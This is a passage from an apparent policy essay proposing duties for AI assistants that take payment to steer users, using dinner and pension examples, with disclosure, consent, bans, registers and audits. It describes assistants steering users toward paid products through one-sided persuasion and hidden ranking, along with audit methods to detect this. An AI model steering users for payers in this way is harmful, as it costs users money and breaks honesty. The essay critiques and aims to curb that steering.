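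Regulators should worry more about assistants steering pension choices than restaurant choices, even when the steering moves fewer people. If a paid listing moves 7 in 100 diners (about the effect of chat placement in the book experiment) to a restaurant they value £5 less, the average loss across all diners is 35p. If a paid listing moves only 1 in 100 savers to the fund that would cost Ruth over £14,000, the average loss across all savers is more than £140, or about 400 times as much.

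The standard proposed here would set six duties:

| Duty | Choices that are cheap and easy to undo | Choices that are costly or hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Plain disclosure | Name the payer beside each paid item | State the ranking criteria and all costs before the user decides |
| Opt-in consent | Before using personal history to promote anything | Also before an agent acts |
| Ban on paid persuasion inside advice | Applies, but separate paid listings are allowed | Applies, and paid listings are banned too |
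| Equal ease of leaving | Applies | Applies |
| Register of steering trials | A short entry for every trial | Plans in advance and full results |
| Outside audit | Random checks | Yearly, with access to instructions and payments |

Each duty has drawbacks. Disclosure is the least burdensome, but too much of it clutters every answer, and a general warning might make people distrust good advice. One line naming the payer avoids most of these problems.

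Opt-in consent would reduce companies' income from personalised promotion. In the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted addictive design features to be opt-in, but that figure covers only respondents who already supported EU action on addictive design. A low opt-in rate wouldn't prove that people dislike personalisation, because many would leave any default alone. Asking users to choose, with neither answer preselected, would be fairer. Asking only once for each purpose would limit click fatigue.

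The ban on paid persuasion is the most contentious part. Advertising helps to fund free assistants, and an adult might reasonably prefer a free assistant that tries to sell her things to one she has to pay for. Many users in Tang and Shin's experiment even preferred the answers that contained advertisements. But under this standard companies could still sell labelled space beside most answers, and a shop's own chatbot could still praise the shop's goods, because customers know it works for the shop. Assistants such as Amazon's Rufus are harder to classify, because they recommend products from many sellers on a site that profits from the sale. A workable test is whether the assistant compares rival sellers' products for the user, in which case the ban should apply.

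American courts protect truthful advertising as speech, so they might strike down a ban on arguments that are true but one-sided. Zac and Gal suggest instead giving AI intermediaries duties like those of a fiduciary, someone who must act in a client's interest. A fiduciary duty would cover the missing exit fee without a list of banned techniques. It would also apply to steering that nobody paid for, but companies would find it harder to know in advance what they may do.

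Few people openly defend making it hard to leave. The best objection to making it easy is that a little friction prevents accidents, such as deleting years of saved conversations with one tap, so the standard should allow a single confirmation. In July 2025 an American appeals court struck down the FTC's popular rule that cancelling a subscription must be as easy as signing up, because the agency had skipped a required step. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would make digital contracts easier to cancel, according to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*. Users who leave an assistant should also be able to take their saved goals and preferences to a rival, though this creates a security risk if a thief can request the same file.

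A register would let outsiders see failed trials as well as successes, as the nudge units' complete records did. Companies would object that they run thousands of tests and that the results are trade secrets. The register could therefore cover only tests that change which option the assistant recommends or how it argues for one, and could publish results after a year's delay. A register might also discourage testing. In 2019, Meyer and colleagues reported that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. A company that feared bad publicity might therefore change its rankings for all users without testing the change. To prevent that, companies should have to register any change they make to a ranking because of a payment, even without a trial.

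Audits take skilled staff and access to confidential instructions. Software could do some of the work, since Zac and Gal found that a neutral language model could detect manipulative framing with moderate accuracy. But moderate accuracy isn't enough to prove wrongdoing. If 500 of 10,000 answers were manipulative, and the software flagged 70% of those and 30% of the rest, it would flag 350 manipulative answers and 2,850 others, so only 11% of its flags would be correct. The flags could still help auditors decide which answers to examine.

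The cost of audits and registers would burden new companies most and could protect large developers from competition. Both duties should therefore apply only above a certain number of users, with no minimum for high-stakes advice. Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine. A regulator could, for instance, choose the auditors and charge the companies a fee.

Paternalism is a fair objection to parts of the standard, particularly the ban on paid listings for pensions, since some users might accept them. The rest mostly restricts companies and leaves users free to choose any fund or restaurant.

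### A dinner and a pension

Ruth asks an assistant for an Italian restaurant near her office for six people, and one restaurant has paid to appear. The assistant bases its main answer on her request, lists the paid restaurant separately underneath, and states who paid. It doesn't praise the paid restaurant or add warnings to its rivals. The company asks for Ruth's consent only if it wants to use her history to choose the advertisement. If the paid restaurant is also one of the best matches, it can appear in the main answer too, and an auditor can check that it appears there no more often than it would without the payment. If these safeguards fail, Ruth has a disappointing dinner and goes somewhere else next time.

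On Monday she asks about her pension. The company is not allowed to take money from any of the twelve funds' providers for this answer. The assistant first asks about her goals, then shows the total cost of every fund, including exit fees, and explains how it ranked them. It can argue for the fund it considers best, because the standard bans only paid persuasion, but it must also give the best reason against that fund. If she wants it to make the switch, it shows her the fund and the charges again and waits for her approval.

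Once a year, an auditor sends the assistant questions from invented savers whose best fund can be calculated, as it could for the investors in Greubel and colleagues' experiment. The auditor counts how often the assistant recommends a worse fund and checks whether its mistakes favour particular providers. This test would also reveal a preference for famous names that no provider had paid for. It would work less well for a saver like Ruth, who also wants to avoid arms manufacturers, because the auditor can't calculate how much extra she should be willing to pay to avoid them.
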